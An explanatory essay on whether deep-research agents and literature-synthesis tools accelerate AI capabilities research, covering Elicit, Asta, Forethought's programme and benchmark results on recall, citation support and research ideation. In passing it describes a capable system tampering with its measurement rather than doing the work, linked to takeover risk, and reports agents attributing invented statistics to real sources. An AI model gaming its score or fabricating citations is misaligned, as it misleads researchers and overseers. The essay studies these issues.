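# Do AI tools for reading and synthesising research speed up AI research itself?

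## The tools, the people who build them, and the objection

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a cited report. It automates literature synthesis, which means finding, comparing and combining published results to say what researchers know. Google released a product called Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Anthropic added a research mode to its assistant Claude that April. Other tools, such as Elicit and Asta, are designed for scientists. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes the agents' common aim as "analyst-level reports", produced through repeated rounds of search and synthesis.

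Many people who build or fund these tools want to improve human understanding, including of the risks from AI. But an agent that can read the literature on vaccines can also read the literature on neural networks, so a tool meant to help people think could speed up the development of more capable AI, perhaps by more than it helps make AI safe. Readers raised this worry with the builders of Elicit as early as 2022.

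### A request and what comes back

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, launched Asta on 25 August 2025. Asta's paper search and literature summaries grew out of two older tools, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Haddad, Bareket and colleagues at the institute published a log of 258,935 queries to those tools in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The queries date from February to August 2025, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data.

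One of the queries concerns how to test language models, the systems behind chatbots. The user argues that people who train these models need benchmarks (standard tests) that measure problem-solving and not just recall of facts, and contrasts knowing the names of Berlin's train stations with planning a new journey. The user then asks for a literature review of efforts to build evaluations that test synthesis rather than memorisation. The log doesn't include names, so the user may be a student or a senior researcher, but the question is an ordinary one in machine learning, since anyone who designs a benchmark has to find out which ones already exist.

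For such a request, the tool retrieves candidate papers from a large scholarly collection, reranks them by relevance and writes a report, usually in about two minutes. The report has several sections, each with a title and a one-sentence summary that expands into the full text. Citations appear next to the claims they support. Clicking one opens a card with the relevant passage and a link to the cited paper, so readers can check a claim without leaving the page.

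*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well deep-research agents answer 65 questions of this type, gathered from laboratory discussions, interviews with leading AI researchers and scientific forums. One is how to stop a language model from overlooking key information in a long text, and answers should cover the model's architecture, training, use and evaluation. Another is what AI agents do well and badly on complex reasoning tasks, judging by research since June 2024. Xu and colleagues welcome the prospect of agents that help with such questions. They describe a "feedback loop for recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development, a loop that other people fear.

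### Two kinds of AI research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find and limit their dangers. The question about long texts belongs to capabilities research, because a good answer makes a model more useful. The request about benchmarks is harder to classify. Developers can use a better test of reasoning to decide what to improve next, and a safety team or regulator can use it to learn what a model can already do. Much machine learning work serves both purposes, so it is hard to say whom a given report has helped.

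Epistemic tools are tools meant to help people form true beliefs and reason well. Deep-research agents are one example. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, has sketched several others. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) include a service that would attach helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Such a service would probably do little to help train neural networks. The worry about speeding up AI research therefore applies much more to some epistemic tools than to others, and most to those that read and write about research.

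Both sides of the argument about research tools appeal to differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The idea is that even where society cannot prevent a dangerous technology, it can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Here, "differential development" means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

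### Elicit as a safety project

Elicit began at Ought, a non-profit machine-learning lab whose mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". In *The plan for Elicit*, Ought argued that AI would greatly increase the world's cognitive power regardless, and that the useful thing to do was to steer that increase. It wanted AI to help more with qualitative research, long-term forecasting and planning than with persuasion, keeping people engaged or military robotics.

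Ought gave three reasons for starting with literature reviews: reviewing was already a rich discipline, nobody can advance a field without knowing what has been done, and researchers wanted help with this task most. In *What Elicit looks like* (2022), Ought made the broader claim that robust research is "the bottleneck for many impactful interventions and decisions" and proposed that language models relieve it by reading more than any human could.

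The safety argument concerned how to train such a system. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two methods. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust a whole system until its final results score well, regardless of what happens inside it. Under process supervision, they split the task into steps that a person can understand, then train and check each step separately. Ought's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person makes the question precise, lists candidate papers, and checks whether each study addresses the question, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has a tolerable risk of bias. They then summarise the studies that pass every check. If none pass, they loosen the question and start again. Someone can inspect each of these steps today, without waiting years to learn whether the advice was good.

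Ought expected two benefits. The nearer-term one was a form of differential development. Data on outcomes are plentiful for short tasks, such as holding a viewer's attention, persuading someone in a brief conversation or designing a toxic molecule. They are hard or impossible to get for long tasks, because nobody can quickly score a thirty-year forecast, an AI policy or a piece of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If developers trained only on outcomes, AI would get good at short tasks well before long ones. Process supervision was supposed to let AI improve at long tasks at a similar pace.

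The more distant benefit was a lower risk of AI takeover. Any measurable score is a stand-in for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system under pressure to raise the score might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. A system made of parts with known roles would leave less room for this. Ought accepted that its preferred method might not win. It conceded that training a whole system at once can almost always improve any single measure, and that more structured systems had lost to this approach in computer vision and language processing.

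Elicit was meant from the start both to help people reason and to prove that a system with inspectable steps could compete. In October 2023 Elicit still listed these as its main contributions to AI safety, but by then its audience had changed. In early 2022 the tool had about 1,500 monthly users, at least 8 percent of them with explicit ties to effective altruism or the rationality community, two movements in which many people worry about AI risk. By August 2022 it had about 10,000 monthly users. Elicit has since become an independent public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and in autumn 2026 it advertised that more than 5 million researchers trusted it. The founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, still discuss their method as process supervision in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Most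 of those 5 million people, though, presumably came to save time on their reading and have no view on how to supervise AI systems.

The objection was raised as early as August 2022, during Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session. One reader cited differential technological development and wondered whether the world should slow research down instead of speeding it up. The reader also asked whether Ought thought Elicit would not meaningfully speed up research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). In a separate discussion of its strategy, Ought granted that Elicit might make "a non-zero contribution to ML capabilities". It expected the tool to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) overall, and promised to change its plans if the downsides turned out to exceed the benefits.

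### The programme called AI for epistemics

Ought's case rested partly on process supervision, one way of building AI. Later writers made a more general case that does not depend on it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* defines the field as both getting AI systems to give answers that lead people toward the truth and building tools that improve their users' reasoning.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden set out the expected benefits in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), arguing that catastrophe would mostly come from mistakes. Very few powerful people want AI to take over, Finnveden observes, but many underestimate the chance that it will. If people held well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. On this view, better tools for thinking would be among the strongest protections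 available.

There is also an argument for acting early rather than waiting for the market to supply the tools. People who start with poor methods of reasoning have trouble recognising better ones, so the poor methods can persist. People may also be more willing to trust a new method before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict.

Finnveden separates AI that helps people understand the world, mainly through forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from AI that helps them build new technology, as in coding, biological research, robotics and AI research itself. Building usually offers faster feedback, more precise mathematical models and problems that split neatly into parts, whereas understanding tends to involve messy evidence from many fields and more political bias. These differences might let developers advance one without the other. Finnveden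 suspects it would be good for understanding to get ahead of building, but is not confident.

Literature synthesis fits this division badly. It is a kind of understanding, but the person who asks for the report may be building something, as the user with the Berlin example perhaps was. Finnveden is also not very enthusiastic about the simplest synthesis tools. The essay describes automating highly structured literature reviews, such as those that pool medical trials, as insufficiently ambitious, because one could do it perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking by much.

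Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) proposes speeding up three groups of applications: epistemic tools, tools that help rivals coordinate, and tools aimed at particular dangers, including the automation of safety research. It accepts that the market will soon produce most of the valuable applications, and that philanthropic effort might bring some of them forward by only weeks or months. But it argues that weeks can matter when AI is changing quickly, because a small speed-up could mean that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it has to counter. It suggests that perhaps 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these applications.

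Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the same programme, responds to the objection that these tools accelerate AI development. It sorts applications by how close they are to that development. Automated negotiation is peripheral and probably has a tiny effect on the pace of AI. Automating research in one field may have a larger effect, because the methods may spill over into automating research elsewhere. For tools of that kind, Forethought proposes weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would generally have been if powerful AI had arrived somewhat later. Any speed-up therefore counts against the tool, but Forethought leaves open how much. *AI for AI for Epistemics* names misleading tools and misplaced trust as the two biggest risks of rapid progress in the field, and does not list faster capabilities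 research among the others.

### The objection in six premises

The acceleration objection is that epistemic tools speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and so may do net harm. Applied to deep-research agents, the objection has six premises.

1. The tools do real research work. Their reports are good enough to replace some of a researcher's own searching and reading, or to supply ideas worth pursuing.
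2. AI researchers use them, including people whose work makes AI more capable.
3. The work that the tools take over holds back progress. Researchers lose enough time to the literature, or miss enough of what it contains, to delay their results.
4. Relieving this constraint raises the overall pace. The hours saved turn into more or better research, and do not simply lengthen the queue for something else that is scarce, such as computing power. If so, literature synthesis is a bottleneck in the strict sense: a task or input whose improvement would raise the overall pace of research noticeably.
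5. The gain also reaches trailing developers, the companies or groups whose best models lag those of the frontier developers, who train the most capable ones.
6. Capabilities research gains more than safety research.

The objection needs all of its first four premises, because each is a step in the argument that the tools speed up AI progress. If the reports are unreliable, or if capabilities researchers ignore them, we can't conclude anything about AI development. If reading never held researchers up, or if they spend every saved hour waiting for computing power, the tools make the work more pleasant but don't change the pace of progress.

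Premise 6 is just as necessary, because without it a faster pace would not mean a worse balance between the two kinds of research. If both sped up equally, some people would still object that governments and the public need calendar time to adapt, but that is a different argument, and it would count against nearly everything that makes AI research more productive. Premise 5 only adds to the objection, since the tools could still do harm through the frontier developers alone if it were false. If it is true, the tools also help more companies get close to the frontier, which may add to competitive pressure and make it harder for any one company to slow down.

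The objection requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the objection about one chance in three. The premises are probably somewhat correlated (researchers are more likely to adopt a tool that is useful), which would raise that figure. They are also matters of degree, so a tool might satisfy all five and still speed up capabilities research so little that its other benefits would easily outweigh the harm.

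## How a deep-research agent works and how far its reports can be trusted

A deep-research agent is a language model working in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts, and a fetch returns the text of one page. After each search or fetch, the model reads the result and chooses its next action. When it stops, it writes a report from the material it has collected.

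The loop distinguishes these agents from retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique in which a program looks up passages on the user's question and a model answers from them. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that fixed sequence with agents that change their plan as they read. For example, an agent may find halfway through that specialists use another name for the problem, and can then search again under that name.

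Deep-research agents mostly report and combine what other people have already written. Agents that run experiments can produce new results, because they write code, train models and measure what happens.

### From a question to a cited report

This example uses a ResearcherBench question about how to stop a language model from overlooking key information in a long text. The paper counts are illustrative, but their scale comes from *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 64 tool calls per question and found about 1,095 candidate papers.

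The agent first turns the question into a plan. It might list six sub-questions: how to measure the problem, and how to address it through the model's architecture, training data, way of representing word positions, instructions and evaluation. The plan also serves as a draft outline of the report.

The agent then searches, usually in two ways. Keyword search ranks papers by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact names but misses papers that describe the same thing in other words. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "ignores the middle of the document" to "position bias", though one embedding can't capture every detail of a paper.

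Many systems merge the two rankings. A common formula, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each paper the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists it appears in. A paper that comes third on one list and tenth on the other gets 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030. It ranks above a paper that comes first on one list but doesn't appear on the other, which gets 1/61, or about 0.016.

Agents also follow citations. They start from a strong paper and add the works it cites and the later works that cite it, which can lead to relevant papers that use different vocabulary. In the example, 54 searches and 10 rounds of following citations yield 1,100 distinct papers.

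Reading all of these in full would take too long, so the agent re-ranks them. A language model scores each title and abstract for relevance to the question, which is slower than comparing embeddings but better at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Suppose 120 papers remain and the agent tries to open the 40 with the highest scores. Three are behind paywalls or on sites that block automated readers, which leaves 37.

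Those 37 papers may run to more than 300,000 words. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, and it may overlook things in a long text. The agent therefore takes notes on each paper and drops the full text. Good notes include more than evidence, because an agent on a long task also has to keep track of failed searches, untested guesses and changes of plan (*AREX*, 2026).

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In the open-source systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a searcher condenses pages into extracts or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this process to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person.

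The last step is to check the report's factual claims and citations. The librarian Aaron Tay describes one safeguard in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. The database gives every passage an identifier, the model cites a passage by writing only its identifier, and ordinary code replaces that with the full reference. The code flags any identifier that matches nothing, so the report can't cite a paper that doesn't exist.

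The report can still cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain. To catch this, a system can have a second model check whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Asta also labels any text without a source as "Model-Generated", according to the *Getting Started Guide* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

### Training on questions with checkable answers

Developers can build such an agent with instructions alone, but many also train the model to search. A common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes in general form. The model attempts each question several times, and a program checks each answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

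For a search agent, an attempt includes every search it makes and every page it reads before answering. Suppose the question is which university employed the first author of the paper that introduced a certain dataset. The agent has to find the paper, then the author, then the employer, but a program can check the final name instantly.

Suppose three of eight attempts succeed. A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

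A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The three successes score about +1.29 and the five failures about −0.77, so the algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method works even on very small models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters went from answering 9 percent of questions exactly right to between 27 and 31 percent, averaged over seven tests, six of which weren't used in its training. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers worked better than rewarding only exact ones, even when the final score counted only exact ones. This may be because partial credit leaves more differences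 within each group for the algorithm to learn from, though the paper doesn't establish this.

Developers could instead train a model to imitate recorded searches by a stronger model. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) argues that imitation ties the model to those recordings, whereas reinforcement learning lets it discover its own strategies. But a right answer rarely shows which step was decisive, so reinforcement learning also encourages pointless searches that happened to precede it. PaperScout, a small agent for finding papers, therefore received feedback on each step, with rewards for finding new relevant papers and penalties for repeating itself.

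It takes hard questions to make an agent search at length, and developers now generate many of them automatically. The synthetic examples in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) involve more tool calls than those in three earlier public datasets. But unlike a hard question with a short answer, a literature review has no single correct result for a program to check. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes how language models can instead grade reports against lists of criteria. The models give a citation score of zero to any claim that needs a source but lacks one.

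This is outcome supervision in Ought's sense, with another model's judgement as the outcome. The training signal is therefore more reliable for finding facts than for weighing them.

### How much of the literature the agents find

Two of the best-known early scholarly systems were PaperQA2, which the research organisation FutureHouse presented in 2024, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenScholar as 6.1 percent better than GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and 5.5 percent better than PaperQA2.

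*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems from all stages of research. One part has 100 computer-science questions that need long answers with citations. A language model grades whether each answer is precise, covers the relevant points and cites sources that support it. Asta's report writer, Elicit and the commercial tool SciSpace all scored about 85 percent or higher. The other commercial tools did not do much better than a simple agent made from a general language model and a search tool, which suggests that much of the ability comes from the underlying model and a good index of papers.

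Agents that run experiments did much worse in the same suite. None completed every step in more than about 5 percent of the research projects it attempted. When Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) added newer models in April 2026, the top scores for coding and for whole projects rose substantially, but those for understanding the literature rose only moderately.

An agent that scores high on a focused question may still cover a whole field poorly. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built trees of related knowledge from Wikipedia and measured how much of each tree a report covered. They scored breadth across the main branches and depth along them, then took the geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, so a report with 80 percent breadth and 40 percent depth gets 57 percent. The best of 16 agents scored 57 percent. A good report might reasonably leave out some of what Wikipedia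 includes, so 100 percent isn't the right target, but the best agent's score still leaves room for large gaps.

ScholarQuest measures recall, the share of all relevant papers that a system finds. On its 1,111 computer-science questions, the best specialised agent, PaperScout, found 31 percent of the relevant papers in its first 100 results. A single search combining keywords and embeddings found 21 percent, and Google Scholar found 8 percent. The Google Scholar figure understates what people can find with it, because a person would try several queries. The test did not include a human comparison.

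General models did better on a smaller set of 100 questions, for which doctoral researchers had reviewed the lists of correct papers. GPT-5.6-Sol found 65 percent of the relevant papers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol's queries averaged three words and Gemini's five, and each GPT-5.6-Sol search produced more than twice as many new candidate papers as a Gemini search.

GPT-5.6-Sol's recall also depended heavily on the type of question. It was 82 percent when the question named a particular task, dataset or experimental setting, but 41 percent when the question set limits on what to include. For example, Pan and colleagues asked for papers on remote replication but not local replication. Agents treated the excluded term as something to look for and found none of the eight correct papers.

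If 60 relevant papers exist for the question about long texts, a recall of 65 percent means that 39 are among the 1,100 candidates and 21 are not. The reader can't tell from the report which ones are missing. Recall can be much lower on deliberately difficult questions. In *AutoResearchBench*, a 2026 set of 1,000 questions on the scientific literature, the strongest models at the time got 9.4 percent right on one of the two task types. On the other, which required a set of papers, the overlap between their lists and the correct ones was 9.3 percent.

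Some agents miss papers because they rely on the short extracts in search results or stop before they have enough evidence, two of the failures that Yu and colleagues describe. Paywalls and anti-bot systems block access to other papers, however well an agent searches. This probably matters less in machine learning than in many other fields, because machine learning researchers post much of their work online for free. But no public index contains failed experiments that nobody wrote up or results that companies keep private.

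### Whether the sources support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They opened the pages the models cited and had a language model compare each page with the claim it was cited for. For the leading models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page may trust the claim too readily.

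Longer searches left a larger share of claims unsupported. The sources cited by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 supported 79 percent of its claims when it was limited to two tool calls, but 17 percent when the limit was 150. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80 to 58 percent. This is a problem for literature synthesis, because finding more of the relevant papers also requires more searching.

The measure is strict, though. It counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain, and it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The test also covers general web research with models from early 2026 or earlier. Scholarly tools may do better, and Tay put the best deep-research tools at around 80 percent in 2025.

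Hirsch and colleagues traced where errors come from in three open-source systems, using 20 questions. They measured citation recall, the percentage of claims needing a source that their citations fully support. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 59 percent, MS-Agent 29 percent and TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, 7 percent.

Summaries of single documents were fairly reliable. About 1 percent of the sampled sentences in MS-Agent's summaries had mistakes, compared with 15 percent in TrajectoryKit's. Errors were much more common when an agent combined several documents. In AI-Q, 71 percent of the sampled sentences in the researcher's notes had a mistake. The orchestrator introduced most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, often by losing a citation or giving an incomplete one.

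Many of these errors are citation mistakes rather than false statements. About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the agent's own material did not support. If 41 percent of claims fail the citation test and 31 percent of those failures are unsupported claims, roughly one claim in eight has no support at all. TrajectoryKit was much worse. Nearly all its errors were unsupported claims, and it often attributed an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

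Its reports nevertheless scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality on DeepResearch Bench, a popular set of 100 doctoral-level tasks. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) explains that the quality score covers comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, while citations are scored separately. A polished report can therefore score well for quality even when few of its citations support its claims.

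Some of the errors are easy to reduce. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts in place of the researcher's notes, and citation recall rose from 65 to 70 percent on a set of 50 questions. But checking claims one at a time can't catch every problem, because agents may also overlook sources that contradict each other or rely too much on whatever they found first. A report can then be misleading as a whole even if every sentence in it is well supported.

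### What one error in twenty costs

Suppose an agent gets one claim in twenty wrong, which is about the rate Tay takes from OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 in ordinary ChatGPT use. A report with 50 claims would then contain 2.5 errors on average. If errors are independent, its chance of having none is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent.

Readers don't know which claims are wrong, so to find the errors they have to check the correct claims too. The graduate students who checked AI-Q's output for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence, though their task was harder than an ordinary check because they also had to classify each fault. At that pace, checking 50 claims takes more than eight hours, or three hours and twenty minutes for each error found. If a link to the exact passage cuts the time to two minutes per claim, checking all 50 takes an hour and forty minutes, or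 forty minutes per error.

At an error rate of one in four, the same hour and forty minutes of checking would find about a dozen mistakes. Checking therefore finds fewer mistakes per hour as agents improve, and readers will probably do less of it, even though most long reports still contain an error.

A researcher can save time by checking only the claims their work depends on. If an experiment depends on five claims, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one is wrong, and checking all five takes ten minutes at the faster pace. Tay recommends using the reports for orientation, to learn a new area's main papers, groups and open questions before reading the papers themselves. An occasional unsupported sentence does little harm in that case, but the time saved is smaller than it first looks because the researcher still has to read the papers.

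### Which parts of a review agents do well

Premise 1 is true of the early stages of a literature review. An agent can quickly collect hundreds of candidate papers, find most of the papers on a clearly stated topic, and summarise single papers with few errors if the underlying model is strong. Summarising a paper is easier than fully understanding it, though. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 68 percent on detailed questions about academic papers in *RPC-Bench*.

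Comparing papers is harder. In one AstaBench task, agents received a set of papers and had to build the kind of table found in literature reviews, with a row for each paper and a column for each property. The best agents in 2025 recovered about 43 percent of the information.

Agents also struggle to recognise which earlier work a new project needs. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 207 recent computer-science papers and asked each lead author which earlier papers had advanced the project or could have done so. They then tested whether search systems could find those earlier papers from the original research question alone. The best embedding search placed 48 percent of them in its top 20 results. An agent that could use embedding search as a tool reached 42 percent, and one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51 percent, although that model may have seen the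 finished papers in training.

The helpful papers were no more similar to the research question than papers the authors had rejected, and almost half came from outside the project's subject area. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed its recall by at most four percentage points, so the main difficulty was knowing what to look for. In a small trial, co-authors on one of the papers marked only about seven papers per question and found 43 to 60 percent of the first author's choices, compared with 24 percent in the best system's first five results.

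Hauser (2025), in *The future of reviews*, describes a review as an exercise in critical thinking that involves seeing patterns, gaps and blind spots as well as summarising findings. Agents are not yet reliable at spotting these patterns, gaps and blind spots. They can do much of a machine-learning researcher's searching and first reading, but the researcher still has to check the important claims and decide what the papers show together.

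## From summarising papers to proposing and judging research ideas

Premise 1 could also be true because deep-research agents supply ideas worth pursuing. Suppose a researcher wants to stop a language model from overlooking the middle of long texts. An agent might recombine known results, for example by suggesting a published remedy for translation models that nobody has tried on this problem. It might propose something new, such as a training method that isn't in any of the papers it read. Or it might judge which of ten proposals would work. An agent could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so each needs its own evidence.

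### AI ideas before anyone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of AI and expert research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), mostly doctoral students, to write one idea each within ten days. The ideas had to be about prompting, which means improving a model's answers by changing its instructions. For every human idea, an AI system wrote one on the same topic.

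The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each of seven topics, it retrieved up to 120 papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, showing the model ten of the best papers each time. It discarded near-duplicates, compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and submitted those that won most often. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. In a small check, experts who guessed which of the rewritten ideas came from AI were right half the time, no better than chance.

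Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could be due to chance. When Si picked the AI ideas by hand from the same pool, they scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the system's picks. This suggests the pool contained better ideas than the system could identify.

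The human ideas weren't the experts' best, though. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas at about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. Reviewers also barely agreed with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and found that the halves' verdicts on the best and worst ideas matched 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

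Generating more ideas had limited value, because only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct. Newer models may produce more varied ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. Models that answer without first reasoning at length produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the claim that an effect does not exist, which human scientists propose more freely. The raters worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the results may differ in machine learning. A null hypothesis can be valuable there too, for instance that a popular training trick makes no difference.

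### Ideas that somebody has already published

A reviewer who doesn't know the source of an idea may take it for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24 percent of the documents had, without acknowledgement, either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work.

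An idea copied in this way can still be useful to a researcher who has never heard of the method, and the agent has then done something close to a literature search. But without a citation, the researcher may spend months repeating a finished project. A tool that supplies unattributed ideas therefore creates extra reading, because someone has to check whether each idea is new.

### What happened when experts carried the ideas out

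Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the 2024 comparison into finished projects. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an AI or human idea at random, without being told which it was. They spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

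| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but that final difference could be due to chance because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

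The result may have arisen because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will succeed. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see whether the method beat a simple alternative and how much computing it used. The impracticality of some AI proposals is a less likely explanation. Six called for recruiting people to judge a model's outputs, and the researchers used a language model instead to save time and money, but the result was the same without those six.

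Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to score lower for excitement afterwards. Experts evidently have trouble judging proposals too, so an AI tool could be useful even if it isn't very accurate.

The experiment covers only a 2024 model's ideas about prompting. Such ideas suit a study like this because testing them takes little computing power, but the results may not carry over to ideas about training large models.

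### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) directly tested a language model's ability to judge research ideas. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around an AI system's safeguards, and asked the model which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test pairs all came from papers published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the results.

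Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 other pairs and gave it an agent that searched for relevant papers. This system was right 77 percent of the time on the full test and 64 percent of the time on the NLP pairs, where human experts were right 49 percent of the time. Without this training, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with the same search agent.

o3's failure matters for the acceleration objection because it suggests that access to the literature isn't enough for good judgement. The improvement came from training on the outcomes of past experiments. A company with private records of its failed experiments could perhaps train a better predictor than one trained on published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked.

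Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of NLP ideas and can test only one idea from each. It would pick the better one about 50 times by choosing at random and about 64 times by using the trained system. The system was also about 64 percent accurate on unpublished ideas. That would be a real gain, but the laboratory still wouldn't know whether either idea in a pair was any good.

General-purpose models have a poor record as judges. In the 2024 comparison, the best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53 percent of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that AI-written reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

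Evans likewise found only weak agreement between automated judges and scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better than leading general models and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was novel. The model learned these preferences, so it may be poor at predicting an idea's results even when it correctly predicts that scientists will approve of it.

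### From the literature to a finished paper

Some systems now carry out a whole project, from reading the literature to writing the paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two that each produced a paper peer reviewers rated good enough to accept. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it by prior agreement. Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

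Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance a weak measure. A developer can cheaply generate and submit many papers, then announce only the ones that were accepted. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

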